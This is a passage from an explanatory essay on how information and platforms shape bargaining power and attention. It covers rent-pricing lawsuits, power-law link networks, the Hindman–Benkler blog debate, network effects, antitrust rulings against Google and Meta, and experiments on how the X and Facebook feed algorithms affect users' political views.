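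Being able to compare prices easily does little to protect buyers from this. In the boots example, the website lowered the ceiling to £82 because the shop across town still charged £80. If pricing software led both shops to raise their prices, and the one across town charged £95, the ceiling would be £97. Buyers could then pay more than they did before the website existed.

American tenants made a similar complaint about rents in late 2022 and early 2023, when they sued RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. They alleged that the software had enabled landlords to collude to raise rents. If that is right, a tenant who compared rents at several buildings may have been choosing among landlords who were no longer competing with one another.

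A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover tenants who paid rent on properties licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, the companies that settled agreed to change their business practices but denied wrongdoing.

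Public authorities have also brought cases. The District of Columbia, for example, reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. These settlements don't show how much the software raised rents, if at all, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The German study is better evidence that pricing software can leave customers worse off.

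### Three conditions for bargaining power

Information gave people bargaining power when they had a real alternative, when one person could act on it without others, and when the other side didn't learn faster. These conditions are a reasonable interpretation of a handful of cases, but the cases differ in many other ways and the conditions haven't been tested as a general rule.

Information gives people bargaining power only if they can recognise a better alternative and use it. Whole life insurance had competing sellers, but customers couldn't easily tell which offer was better. The owner of a small boat in Kerala could find out that sardines were selling for more elsewhere along the coast, but the price difference might not cover the fuel to get there.

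People who cannot gain much alone may need an organisation to act for them. Kerala's cooperatives gave fishermen another source of credit. American tenants obtained their settlement through a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Information was useful in both cases, but the fishermen also needed a lender and the tenants needed a court.

The third condition may hold for only a few years. Brown and Goolsbee's data end in 1997, soon after the insurance websites opened. The data show that customers got a better price, but not whether insurers later found a way to reverse that gain.

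## Who is heard when anyone can publish

Someone who learns the going price of a used car can act on it alone, but someone who learns that the town bridge has failed its inspection needs an audience. The internet seemed to offer one to everybody. In 1997, when the US Supreme Court struck down the indecency law that had prompted Barlow's declaration, it wrote that anyone with a phone line could become "a town crier". In *What Is the Online Public Sphere Good For?*, the political scientist Matthew Hindman (2008) cites surveys in which about 12 million Americans kept a blog, or online journal, and about a tenth of those blogs dealt mainly with politics.

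Cheap publishing increases the number of writers, but not the time people have to read. Suppose 120 million people each follow five blogs, and there are 12 million blogs to choose from. If readers spread themselves evenly, every blog would have 50 readers, and no writer could warn a whole town about an unsafe bridge. Real audiences are far less equal, and they would probably be unequal even if nobody tried to make them so.

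### How links pile up on a few sites

In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, Barabási and Albert (1999) studied the links among 325,729 web pages. The average page had about five links, but a few had thousands. The number of pages with k incoming links followed a power law, proportional to 1/k^2.1, so pages with 1,000 links were about 126 times rarer than pages with 100. If people had linked to pages at random, almost no pages would have had hundreds of links.

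Barabási and Albert explained the pattern by preferential attachment, the tendency of new pages to link to pages that already have many links. Their model has three steps:

1. Start with a handful of pages.
2. Add new pages one at a time, each with the same number of links to existing pages.
3. Choose where each link goes by lottery, giving every existing page a chance proportional to the links it already has.

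If three pages have six links, three links and one link, the next link has a 60% chance of going to the first page. If it does, that page's chance of getting the following link rises to 64%. Pages that join early benefit most. On average, a page that joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size has ten times as many links as one that has just joined.

Barabási and Albert then removed each ingredient in turn. When new pages chose their targets with equal probability, the very popular pages disappeared. When the network stopped growing, the power law appeared at first but didn't last. The full model produced an exponent of about 3, compared with 2.1 on the real web. A lower exponent means more giant sites, so the web was more unequal than the model predicted.

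A power law does not prove that preferential attachment caused it, although *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that people often treat it as proof. In *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler (2006) describes a rival explanation by the computer scientists Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman. They proposed that each site grows at its own rate, perhaps because of its quality or marketing budget. This also produces a power law if new sites keep appearing fast enough. Under preferential attachment, the oldest sites should be the most popular, but Adamic and Huberman found no relationship between a site's age and its popularity. Barabási and Albert replied that older pages did have more links on average, but they had to add individual growth rates to their model.

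Preferential attachment can also arise without anyone preferring popular pages. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) describes how it emerges when a writer lands on a random page, follows one of its links and then links to the page they reach. A page with 100 incoming links can be reached by 100 routes, so the writer is more likely to end up there, even without knowing that it is popular. Attention can therefore become concentrated without gatekeepers, the people or organisations that decide what reaches an audience, so removing the old ones would not be enough to prevent it.

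### Ten thousand sources, then a million

Attention concentration is the share of all viewing, reading or linking that goes to the most popular sources. A simple way to model how this share changes when many more people publish is to assume that each source's audience is proportional to 1/rank, so the second source has half the audience of the first, the third has a third, and so on.

The top ten's share of attention is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, which is 2.93, divided by the same sum for all the sources. With 10,000 sources that total is 9.79, so the top ten hold about 30% of attention. With 1,000,000 sources the total is 14.39 and their share is about 20%, so having a hundred times as many sources reduces the top ten's share by only about a third.

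If readers make ten million visits a day, each of the top ten sources gets about 200,000 on average, while the 990,000 sources below the first 10,000 get about three each. Yet the extra sources also spread attention more widely near the top. Half of all attention goes to 75 sources in the smaller world and to about 750 in the larger one. The example therefore gives fair support both to pessimists, who can point to the top ten, and to optimists, who can point to the 750.

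The result depends heavily on how steeply audience size falls with rank. The 1/rank rule corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 2. With an exponent of 2.1, the top ten of a million sources would have about 11% of the total audience.

### The same songs, with and without a chart

Popular work may simply be better, in which case unequal audiences would reflect readers' judgement. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this in an experiment known as Music Lab, in which 14,341 people could listen to unfamiliar songs on a website and download the ones they liked.

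Salganik and colleagues showed all participants the songs, but also showed some of them how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. They divided the people who saw these counts into separate groups, each with its own counts starting from zero. If quality alone determined success, the same songs should have been the most popular in every group.

Showing people counts of how popular each song was made success more unequal. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs took off in different groups. Both effects grew when the researchers made popularity more prominent. Quality, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

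Because participants were randomly assigned to see the counts or not, the experiment is good evidence that visible popularity causes inequality. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is for political writing, where readers have loyalties and can check some of the facts. But it suggests that a leading commentator may have risen partly through early luck, and that several others might have done just as well.

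### Who had the readers in the 2000s

In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), Hindman tracked nearly three million web pages to measure how far the web had widened political debate in the United States. He concluded that the internet had empowered a small set of elites, most of them already familiar.

In *Voice, Equality, and the Internet*, an early draft of the book, Hindman (2007) counted links to sites on six political topics, including abortion and gun control. For each topic, he used software to follow links three steps outwards from 200 sites listed by Google, and did the same from 200 listed by Yahoo. In nine of these twelve searches, ten sites received more than half of all the links to sites on the topic.

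The number of links to a site is only a rough guide to how many people read it. In one dataset, the correlation between links and visits was 0.70 across all sites (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.12 outside the 500 most visited. Links can therefore identify the most visited sites, but they are little help in estimating how many readers an obscure site has.

Hindman therefore also used records of visits from Hitwise, a company that tracked the browsing of ten million American households. News and media sites received 3% of all visits, and political sites 0.1%. Among the 970 political sites that Hitwise tracked in February 2006, the top fifty received 62% of the traffic and the top ten about 31%. The 1/rank rule predicts 60% and 39%, which is close for the top fifty but too high for the top ten.

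The news audience was more concentrated online than in print. The ten most popular news sites had 29% of visits, while the ten largest newspapers had 19% of newspaper circulation and the ten largest magazines 27% of magazine circulation. The New Atlantis' *The True Face of Digital Democracy* quotes Hindman's finding that major papers such as the *New York Times* had about 2.5 times as large a share online as in print. Very small outlets also gained, with sites below the top 500 receiving more than a quarter of visits. Mid-sized outlets lost share, since those ranked 101 to 500 had 35% of newspaper circulation but only 22% of visits to news sites.

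Readership can become more concentrated nationally even as each reader gains more choice. Imagine 100 equal towns, each with one newspaper sold only there. The ten largest papers have only 10% of national circulation, but no reader has a choice. If all the papers go online and ten of them attract 40% of readers, concentration has quadrupled and most local editors have lost readers, but everyone can now choose among 100 papers. Hindman acknowledged that part of his result came from exposing local monopolies to competition.

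Hindman's evidence on who the successful bloggers were is harder to explain away. He looked for every political blog with more than 2,000 visitors a day in December 2004 and found 86, in a country of about 300 million people. The traffic service he used did not cover every blog, so he will have missed some. He found details about 75 of the bloggers, who were overwhelmingly white and male. About two-thirds had attended an elite college or university, and nearly all had worked as lawyers, professors, journalists, senior managers or technology professionals.

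Hindman also compared the top thirty bloggers with thirty columnists at four leading newspapers. The columnists included more women and more people from ethnic minorities. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Digital Delusion*, he said that 75% of the bloggers had an advanced degree, compared with about a third of the columnists. He accepted that online debate had become more meritocratic in many ways because it was good at finding expertise. But he thought this was bad for people without such credentials who wanted to be heard. The interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, replied that working people hadn't appeared much on CBS News either.

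### Can good work rise from an obscure site?

Gladstone's reply resembles the argument Benkler made before Hindman's book came out. Benkler accepted that attention online was very unequal. But no large democracy had ever let everyone speak and be heard by everyone else, so he thought the internet should be compared with the commercial mass media, where a few owners and editors addressed an audience that could hardly answer.

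He also argued that an obscure writer can be heard without a large audience. Sites on the same subject tend to link to one another, and in a small enough cluster many of them have a moderate number of readers. Those readers pick out what is worth repeating, the cluster's better-known sites pass it on to larger ones, and some of it eventually reaches newspapers and television. Because there are many such routes, no single owner can easily block them all.

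Benkler's main example comes from the 2004 presidential election. Sinclair, a company whose television stations reached a quarter of American households, planned to show a film attacking the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, shortly before the vote. A reader emailed a popular blog, Talking Points Memo, to suggest a boycott of Sinclair's advertisers, and the blog discussed the idea. Nick Davis then set up a website on a Monday to organise the boycott, and by Friday about 300,000 people had visited it.

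Hindman objected to Benkler's evidence about clusters, which relied heavily on a study by David Pennock and others. The study found that links were more evenly spread in some groups of sites, but Hindman pointed out that in most of the categories it covered, more than 90% of links followed a winners-take-all pattern. The exceptions had particular reasons to be different. A wedding photographer in Maine, for example, doesn't compete with one in Florida. In Hindman's own data, links to political sites were distributed much more like links to online shops than links to photographers' sites.

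He also looked into who was behind two of the best-known cases of bloggers bringing down powerful people. The anonymous poster who helped discredit documents CBS had used in a report on George W. Bush's military service was a prominent Atlanta lawyer and Republican activist. The anonymous blogger who published a congressman's emails to a teenage page in 2006 worked for a large advocacy group, whose managers had stopped him from taking the emails to the press. Blogs helped both men get around an institution, which supports Benkler's claim that there are more routes to the public, but neither man was an ordinary citizen without connections.

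Famous cases can't show how well the routes work, because they leave out the posts that failed to rise. A proper test would start with a sample of valuable posts by unknown writers and count how many reached a wide audience. Neither Benkler nor Hindman had such a count. The best songs in the Music Lab experiment usually did well, which suggests that the best posts might too, but the results also suggest that the success of much decent work would depend on luck.

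Whether audiences became more concentrated online also depends on which older medium the web is compared with. Hindman preferred newspapers and magazines, because the web was still mostly text, and found that concentration had increased. He conceded that online news audiences might be less concentrated than television's. Since most people had got their political news from television, Benkler's comparison is better for judging what the public gained. Hindman's figures are better evidence against the stronger claim that the internet gave ordinary people an equal voice.

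### Whether the same people stay on top

A top ten can keep the same share of attention for years while its members change. Suppose ten commentators have 30% of a country's readers. If the same ten are there for twenty years, politicians learn whom to court, and outsiders have little hope of replacing them. If five of the ten are replaced by new people every year, the top ten still has 30% of readers, but just over a hundred people will have been in it by the twentieth year, and outsiders have a much better chance of joining.

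The early blogs showed some of this turnover. Hindman noted in a draft that the top ten had been fairly stable for several years, but in *Not the Digital Democracy We Ordered* (December 2008) he wrote that the leading individual blogs of 2004 already seemed "quaint". Individual amateurs had lost ground to organisations, some new and some very old, that had hired groups of bloggers, such as *The Atlantic*, *Time*, *Politico* and *The Huffington Post*. Online audiences had also become more concentrated during the 2008 election campaign.

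Leading sites also have to work to keep their position. According to Areo Magazine, Hindman's 2018 book compares building an online audience to pumping air into a balloon with a slow leak, because readers drift away unless a site keeps publishing and improving. Large sites can spread the cost of this over more readers. The book found that the news audience was still highly concentrated around a few national outlets. But most of its detailed figures are from 2004 to 2006, when people mainly visited separate websites. They are a poor guide to audiences in 2026, when many people follow individual creators on video and social media.

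Counting sites can also miss writers who gain a following within them. Daily Kos, the most popular liberal blog, let its readers publish their own posts. In a comment on Hindman's 2008 essay, Dave Karpf pointed out that Nate Silver had started there under a pseudonym, built a following with accurate election forecasts and then launched a successful site, FiveThirtyEight. Karpf thought newcomers had much less chance of rising through a blog written by one person. Silver depended on the people who ran Daily Kos, who had chosen to let strangers post. Benkler saw a danger in depending on any one company in this way, and warned that Google could become a "supernode" powerful enough to bring back something like the old mass media.

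## How platforms became the new gatekeepers

Google, which Benkler feared would become a "supernode", began as one search engine among many. In the late 1990s people could also choose AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and others. Vaheesan works for a group that wants Google broken up, but he recalls in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that it overtook these rivals with a cleaner page and better results. Millions of people separately chose Google, and it came to decide what readers found across most of the web, though nobody had appointed it to do so.

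Stratechery's *Aggregator's AI Risk*, an essay from a newsletter on the technology business, explains how open publishing can lead to this:

1. Publishing becomes almost free, so there is far more to read, watch and buy than anyone can look through.
2. Finding the right thing becomes the hard part, and people go to whichever service does it best.
3. Publishers and sellers have to appear on that service because their audience starts there. The service can easily do without any one of them.
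4. Advertisers follow the audience, and their money pays for improvements that attract more people.

Local newspapers once held a similar position. Printing presses were expensive, and readers and advertisers each wanted the paper that already had the other, so many towns had only one paper. Free distribution made owning a press much less valuable. On this account, the abundance of information that followed ruined those newspapers and also made platforms the new gatekeepers.

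Social media companies became gatekeepers by making publishing easier. *The web was always about redistribution of power. Let's bring that back*, a personal essay by a supporter of the early web, concedes that the web's first publishers came from a narrow and fairly wealthy group. Everyone else needed a way to publish without learning web code or paying for hosting. Facebook and similar platforms (services that companies run and other people use to publish, search, trade or communicate) met that need, and so a few companies came to set the terms on which most people publish.

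### Why a better rival can fail

A service has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose a messaging service's value to each user is its quality score plus 0.1 for every user it has. An incumbent with a quality of 5 and 90 users has a value of 14. A rival with 10 users gets only 1 point from them, so to win anyone over it needs a quality above 13, more than two and a half times the incumbent's.

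A rival with a quality of 6 would fail, even though it is the better product. With 10 users it is worth 7, so nobody would leave the incumbent, which is worth 14. Yet if all 100 people used the rival, each would get 16. More information doesn't solve this problem. Even if all 90 of the incumbent's users read a review proving that the rival is better, each would still be right to stay unless the others moved too.

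The trap is weaker when people can use both services at once, because they can try the rival without leaving their friends. It disappears if the two services can exchange messages (interoperability). Both then reach the same 100 people, so the rival's quality only has to be slightly above 5.

Many platforms also connect two groups, such as diners and restaurants, or readers and advertisers. Economists call these two-sided markets. The platform often charges one group nothing because the other group pays to reach it.

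Suppose a restaurant gets 400 bookings a month through a website that is free for diners, and earns £10 on each before paying the site. If the restaurant left the site, 100 of those diners would still find it, bringing in £1,000. The site can therefore charge up to £7.50 a booking before the restaurant would do better to leave. If most diners also checked a second website, so that 300 of them would still find the restaurant, the first site could charge no more than £2.50. The site's bargaining power depends on how many diners look nowhere else, and those diners may never learn what the restaurant pays.

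### Scale, defaults and data

Large sites can also improve faster. In *The Internet Trap* (2018), Hindman describes an early Google experiment that showed some users more results per page. Their pages loaded a fraction of a second more slowly, and they were more likely to leave. Small differences in speed or design compound over months, and Hindman argues that big companies are much better placed to find and pay for improvements.

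A site with more visitors can detect small improvements faster. Suppose 5% of a site's visitors click on a link, and a new design would raise that to 5.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the site must show each design to about 760,000 people. That takes less than four hours for a site with ten million visitors a day, but five months for one with 10,000. Thirty successive improvements of 2% each would raise clicks by about 80%, and only the large site could find them in a reasonable time. Scale doesn't guarantee success, though, since Yahoo and MySpace were large and still declined.

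Companies can also buy an advantage. Evidence in the US government's search case against Google showed that the company paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing had about 80% of searches. That figure probably overstates the effect of being the default, because people who like Microsoft's products may be more likely to use Edge.

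In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues separated these explanations with an experiment on American desktop users. When they made Google users choose between Google and Bing, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep it. Many users whose default they changed to Bing never switched back. Most people stay with Google because they think it is better, and some think so because they haven't tried anything else. The Beijing students made a similar mistake when they ignored foreign news until someone paid them to read it.

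A popular service also learns a great deal about its users. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that the companies behind such services learn more about their users than the users can find out about them. In her account, a company records what people search for, watch and buy. It uses some of the records to improve the service and the rest, which she calls "behavioral surplus", to predict what each person will do next. It then sells advertisers the chance to act on the predictions.

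Her claims about who knows what are well supported. Her further claim, that companies use this knowledge to steer behaviour, needs different evidence, because a company can predict that someone will buy running shoes without having made them want the shoes. Knowing about a customer gives a company bargaining power only if it can vary the terms it offers, as the letting company did when it raised one tenant's rent but not her neighbour's.

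### What the courts decided about Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google handled about 90% of American searches in 2020, and about 95% of those on phones. American law allows a company to win a monopoly by having the best product, and Mehta praised the quality of Google's search engine. But he found that Google had broken the law by making exclusive agreements to be the default search engine, which kept rivals from the users they needed.

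The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused in September 2025. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, he instead limited exclusive deals and ordered Google to give rivals access to some of its data and search results and to disclose important changes to its advertising auctions. Google may still pay Apple and others for default placement as long as the deal isn't exclusive.

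Both sides have appealed. The states that joined the case argue that unless the appeals court bans the payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replies that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. The 2025 experiment partly supports each side, because it found that most users would pick Google anyway but that a paid default stops people from finding out that they might like a rival.

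The government's second case was about advertising on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server offers the empty space to exchanges, which collect bids from advertisers and pick a winner in the moment before the advert appears. Google owned a leading tool at each stage: the DFP ad server for publishers, the AdX exchange, and AdWords for advertisers.

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally monopolised ad servers, where it had 91% of the market, and ad exchanges. She also found it had unlawfully tied the two products together. Google won on one count because the government hadn't proved a monopoly in advertiser networks, as PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) explains.

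One of the practices at issue was "last look", which let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. If a rival exchange bid £2 for a space that an AdX advertiser thought was worth £3, the advertiser might have bid £2.50 to be safe without last look. With it, AdX could win at £2.01, and the publisher lost the other 49p. Publishers, including newspapers that had once been gatekeepers themselves, put up with such terms because Google's advertisers were hard to reach any other way.

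Brinkema also declined to break up the company. Her order of September 2026 bans last look and requires AdX to send live bids to competing ad servers. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google must also connect its tools to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and AdWords must not favour Google's own exchange. The order lasts six years, as Google proposed. PPC Land reports four practical reasons why she did not order a sale: there was no obvious buyer, the market changes quickly, appeals would delay any sale for years, and small publishers that use DFP for free might suffer.

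Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, objects that Judge Brinkema played down evidence that Google had replaced each unpopular tactic with a new one. If publishers can reach Google's advertisers through other tools, they lose less by leaving, and Google's bargaining power should fall without a sale. But someone has to check that the bids are equal. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". The Justice Department called the outcome substantial relief and said it was considering its options.

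European officials were less willing to rely on rules to address much the same conduct. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and believes only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). Google has asked a court to annul the fine.

### TikTok and the case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020. It argued that Meta had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying two rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

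The case depended on which apps compete with Meta's. The FTC counted only Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, which left Meta with about 30% of the time people spent on these apps. Even without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, down from an estimated 58% in 2022. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a company with a market share below 75%.

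Boasberg relied most on an experiment by the economist John List, whom Meta had hired as an expert. List recruited 6,000 people and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The paid group cut their use of the app by about two-thirds. Apart from the other Meta app, YouTube gained the most time, followed by TikTok. Relative to how much people already used each app, Snapchat also gained a disproportionate amount of time, but less than TikTok or YouTube.

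List also studied India's 2020 ban on TikTok. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of other countries that had matched India's use of the apps before the ban, Facebook use hadn't changed and Instagram use had risen by about 25%. TikTok had evidently been taking a lot of time from both.

TikTok reached the United States in 2018, when Facebook had been growing for 14 years. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans used TikTok every month. It got around the network effect by showing people videos from strangers instead of depending on their friends. A program selects the videos in its main feed by predicting what each viewer will want to watch. If each additional user added only 0.02 to the value of the service in the messaging example, the incumbent would be worth 6.8, and a rival with 10 users would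 need a quality above 6.6 instead of above 13.

TikTok's rise is the best evidence that a platform's lead can erode, but it doesn't show that anyone with a good idea could do the same. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was already a large Chinese technology company and could afford to advertise heavily. TikTok is also a gatekeeper itself, because its software selects most of what its users watch.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out another limit of the ruling. Boasberg decided only that the FTC hadn't proved Meta held a monopoly in 2025, whatever power it might have had when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. If those purchases removed serious rivals, TikTok's later arrival didn't make up for the years users went without that competition. The FTC has appealed and was still pressing to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against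 Meta* (2026).

### What European rules have changed

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for companies that many businesses depend on to reach customers, without requiring a court to find a monopoly first. The main tests are a market value of at least €75 billion or a high European turnover, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The rules first applied in March 2024, to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

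Apple now has to let European iPhone owners install apps from other companies' app stores, and new phones show people a choice of browsers. The companies may not rank their own services above competitors' or combine users' data from different services without consent. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users either accept tracking for personalised adverts or pay for a subscription.

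The Act has so far changed what the companies must offer much more than which services people use. WhatsApp has to exchange messages with any rival that asks, the remedy that removed the trap in the messaging example. Only two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket, were ready to connect when Meta opened the system in late 2025. Some small browsers gained from the choice screens. Aloha told Reuters that its EU users had risen by 250% in March 2024, although from a low base. But Google still handled roughly nine in ten European searches in 2025.

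Weakening one gatekeeper can also strengthen another. Google removed some of its hotel features from European search results to comply with the Act, and reported that clicks to hotels' own booking pages then fell by up to 30%. It said the traffic went to large booking sites, which charge hotels commission. Google has an interest in reporting this, but the restaurant example is a reason to take it seriously.

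### What users get for nothing

Stratechery argues that platforms succeed "because users like them", and there is good evidence that users gain a lot. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free services. The typical Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month, and some participants actually had to give it up in exchange for the money. The typical answer for a year without any search engine was $17,530.

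The search figure came from hypothetical questions, which people can answer carelessly. It also measures the value of all search engines together, and someone who lost only Google could use Bing and would need far less compensation. But even a small fraction of that sum would be a large gain in capability for people who pay nothing, and a search company can provide that gain while negotiating hard terms with publishers.

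Social media valuations are harder to interpret because of network effects. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have all the students at their university, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have them all leave Instagram. Many used an app they would rather nobody used, because being the only one without it was worse.

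So heavy use doesn't prove that people are glad a service exists. Stratechery partly concedes this when it adds that network effects make it almost impossible for alternatives to be as attractive. The objection applies much less to search, where users get good results whether or not their friends use the same engine.

Free services can also get worse for users without charging them money. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big platforms used the internet's openness "as a ladder for themselves", then denied it to others once they were dominant. Facebook's advertising fits part of that description. Facebook showed few adverts on its mobile app at first, then tripled their share of the feed between 2014 and 2022. Boasberg, who ruled in Meta's favour, wrote that once the app had a foothold Meta "squeezed it for all it was worth".

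### What a market share can show

Market share is most useful for judging bargaining power, and only if it measures the right thing. Google's 91% share of ad servers suggested that publishers had few alternatives, and the evidence about last look showed how that hurt them. Meta's 30% share of users' time is a reasonable guide to whether an advertiser who wants to reach Americans in general could go elsewhere. But a dance teacher whose pupils all arrange their classes in one Facebook group depends entirely on Facebook, whatever Meta's share is.

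A platform's share of use doesn't measure its authority, since people can spend an hour on Facebook without believing much of what they read. It also doesn't measure whether users' capability has risen or fallen. Google's share of searches would be the same whether people stayed for its quality or because they had never tried anything else.

A company can gain more control over what people see while losing market share. As Meta lost people's attention to TikTok, it filled Facebook and Instagram with short videos from strangers, which its software selects. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends.

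## What control over feeds and rankings can do

Researchers have tested whether platforms like Facebook, TikTok and X can change what people think by controlling what they see. In experiments on tens of thousands of users, they mostly changed the order of people's feeds and then asked about their opinions.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Early social media feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most platforms now use a feed algorithm, a program that chooses and orders the posts. X (2026) has published code for its main feed, called "For You", which works roughly like this:

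1. Collect recent posts from accounts the user follows, and search the rest of the platform for posts that match the user's past activity.
2. Remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. Predict how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on.
4. Multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results to get the post's score. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.
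5. Lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author, then show the posts with the highest scores.

The weights make a large difference. The company, then called Twitter, released an earlier version of its code in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that a repost appeared to count for twice as much as a like, and a reply for 27 times as much as a like.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a careful summary of the council's budget, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. With those weights, the summary's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.02 + 27 × 0.005, or about 0.2. The user has a 4% chance of liking an angry post that accuses the council of theft, the same 2% chance of reposting it and a 3% chance of replying. The angry post scores 0.85, so it appears well above the summary, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

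This calculation doesn't refer to politics, but it can still favour one side. If posts by one party's activists have a 3% chance of getting a reply and the other party's posts have a 2% chance, they score 0.85 and 0.58, so the first party gets more of the feed even if nobody at the company wanted that. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says X's conservative lean in 2023 may have arisen this way.

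Timothy Graham, who studies social media at Queensland University of Technology, points to research from 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X. It found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. This makes it less likely that Musk created X's lean to the right, but the company still chooses the algorithm's weights and could change them.

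### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. About three-quarters of them had been using For You, the default, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

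Switching on the For You feed moved people's opinions to the right. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. And 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%.

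On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. There was no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates for individual questions are imprecise. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points. The combined index is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any single question. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to be sure.

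Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the For You feed. Political activists had a larger share in For You, at 27% compared with about 22%, and so did entertainment accounts. The conservative share of political posts was only slightly higher in For You, at 34% compared with 31%. The algorithm therefore changed the amount of news in people's feeds far more than the political balance.

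### Why switching it off changed so little

Earlier experiments had suggested that feed algorithms had no political effect. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

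People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw a considerably different mix of posts. According to the researchers' press release, reprinted in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%, while posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6% of the feed, rose by 69%. But political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change detectably.

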